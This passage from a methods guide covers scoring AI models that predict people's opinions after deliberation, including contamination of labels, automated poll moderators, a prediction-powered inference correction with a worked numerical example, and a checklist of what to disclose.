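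When Jang and colleagues gave the plant a fictional name, they also removed the date and nearby place names. But they kept the references to Fukushima and a local geological fault, and the figures from the official booklet, so a model might still have recognised the case. The new name also had other effects, with GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming falling from 45.0% to 18.7%, much further from the real result. Renaming a case is therefore an imperfect way to isolate a model's knowledge of the outcome.

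Unpublished individual answers are safer labels than published totals. A newspaper may report that 59% of a panel favoured resuming construction, but it won't usually report that a particular member changed her mind. If the Shin-Kori organisers still have the individual answers from the later surveys, they could score a model's predictions against those answers without publishing them.

The strongest option is to run a new human deliberation and keep the answers private until the researchers have scored the predictions. This is expensive, which is why test builders turn to AI facilitators.

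### Check who moderated the poll

Some deliberative polls used automated moderators. The table lists the four polls behind DeliberationBench, with the number of American participants Hewitt and colleagues report for each.

| Poll | Participants | Moderator |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Human |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Automated |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Check with organisers |
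| Meta Community Forum on chatbots (2023) | 393 | Check with organisers |

The 2019 event took place face to face, and Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022) records that it had facilitators. The 2021 climate poll used Stanford's automated platform. Stanford's *Online Deliberation Platform* also lists projects in Japan, Hong Kong, Chile and Canada, but these are only examples, so a poll's absence from the list doesn't show that people moderated its discussions. *Beyond Polarization* describes the Meta forums as online polls, so it is worth asking whether people or software moderated them.

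An automated moderator doesn't necessarily make the labels circular. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023) write in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* that Stanford's system can be set up to mirror the way people moderate a deliberative poll. The system was in use by early 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020). The climate poll predates the models that researchers now test, and the moderator's functions don't include arguing about policy.

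The climate labels are therefore probably independent of today's models. Researchers should check each new poll, because later versions of a platform could use a language model to summarise the discussion or suggest questions.

### Correct the score when AI help is unavoidable

Schroeder and colleagues advise against evaluating a model on labels it influenced, but a researcher who can't collect enough unassisted labels can use a small number of them to correct the score. The method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). It combines many error-prone measurements with a few trusted ones, uses the trusted ones to estimate the average error in the rest, and then subtracts that error. Survey statisticians have long used a similar calculation called the difference estimator.

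The original method uses a machine's predictions as the measurements that are easy to collect. Here, the easily collected measurement is whether the tested model's prediction matches an assisted label, and the trusted one is whether it matches an unassisted label.

Suppose a model predicts 66% of 2,000 assisted labels correctly. The researchers take 200 further items at random from the same pool of people and questions. For each, they collect a label without AI and then another with AI. They compare both labels with the model's sealed prediction:

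- Assistance turns the prediction from wrong to right on 18 items, or 9%.
- Assistance turns it from right to wrong on six items, or 3%.
- On the other 176 items, assistance makes no difference to whether the prediction is right.

Assistance therefore raises the score by 9 − 3 = 6 points, and the researchers subtract this from the score on the 2,000 items:

corrected score = 0.66 − (0.09 − 0.03) = 0.60

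The margin of error has two sources. The 200 items give only an estimate of assistance's effect, and the 2,000 items give only an estimate of the assisted score. The effect is +1 for 9% of items, −1 for 3% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.06², or 0.1164. The variance of the assisted score is 0.66 × 0.34, or 0.2244. The 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.1164 ÷ 200 + 0.2244 ÷ 2,000) = 0.05

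The corrected score is therefore 0.60, plus or minus 0.05. If the researchers had used only the 200 unassisted labels and found the same accuracy, the margin would have been 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200), or 0.07.

The correction is more precise than using the 200 unassisted labels alone because it adjusts for chance in which items were chosen. If those items happened to be hard, the model might score 0.56 on their unassisted labels and 0.62 on their assisted ones. A researcher with only the unassisted labels would report 0.56. But the model scores 0.66 on the assisted labels for the 2,000 other items, and subtracting the 0.06 gap from that still gives a corrected score of 0.60.

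The gain is modest, since the 2,000 assisted labels and 200 pairs together give about the same precision as 350 unassisted labels. Even an unlimited number of assisted labels would leave a margin of almost 0.05, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), sets the weight of the assisted labels according to how informative they are. If they are uninformative, the estimate depends almost entirely on the trusted labels. In this example the weight would be about 0.7, which reduces the margin only from 0.052 to 0.047.

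Researchers can calculate how many pairs they need before the study starts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for studies with a large supply of cheap measurements. The number of trusted labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the cheap measurements and the trusted labels. The correlation here is 0.75, so the saving could reach 56%. With only 2,000 assisted labels, the paper's full formula gives a smaller saving: for a margin of 0.03, researchers would need about 580 pairs, compared with about 1,020 unassisted labels alone. Each pair also requires two rounds of reflection, so the method saves money only if assisted labels are much cheaper than unassisted ones.

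The 200 items must come from the same population as the 2,000. If the researchers choose familiar topics for the pairs because people can answer them quickly, they may underestimate the effect of assistance on harder questions. They must calculate a separate correction for each tested model, since the same change in a label can raise one model's score and lower another's. If people reflected in groups or answered several questions each, the real margin of error will be wider than the formula gives.

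The biggest risk is that a person's first answer anchors her second. After the woman says she wants to halt construction, she may stick to that answer to be consistent, even if the AI would have persuaded her had she used it from the start. Suppose AI help raises the score by nine points among the 2,000 who had it from the start, but by only six among the 200 who first answered without it. The true unassisted accuracy is then 0.57, and the corrected score of 0.60 is three points too high. The assisted score would probably be lower on the 200 items than on the 2,000, at around 0.63 rather than 0.66, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

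Asking for the assisted answer first would be worse, because people would still remember what the AI told them when they answered without it. Researchers could leave several weeks between the two answers, although other events might then change people's views. They could also have some people answer twice without AI, to see how often answers change anyway. If the label describes a group rather than one person, they can avoid asking anyone twice by giving the same question to two randomly chosen groups, one with AI and one without.

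### What to disclose

A published score on reflective labels should come with enough information for readers to judge whether the labels were independent:

- every AI system that took part in the reflection, including moderators and summarisers, with its version, instructions and role
- how often the tested model's predictions matched the facilitator's lean, and how the researchers measured that lean
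- when the researchers recorded the predictions, and who or what had access to them before the labels were final
- how they assigned people to facilitators, how many dropped out of each group, and whether participants used other AI tools
- the scores on assisted and unassisted labels, with the number of each, and the scores for predicting no change and for always predicting the majority answer
- the adoption rate, if they measured it
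- how soon after reflection people gave their final answers, and the results of any follow-up
- whether the labels or overall results were public before the model was trained, and how the researchers checked for leakage
- any statistical correction, including how they chose the double-labelled items and which answer people gave first
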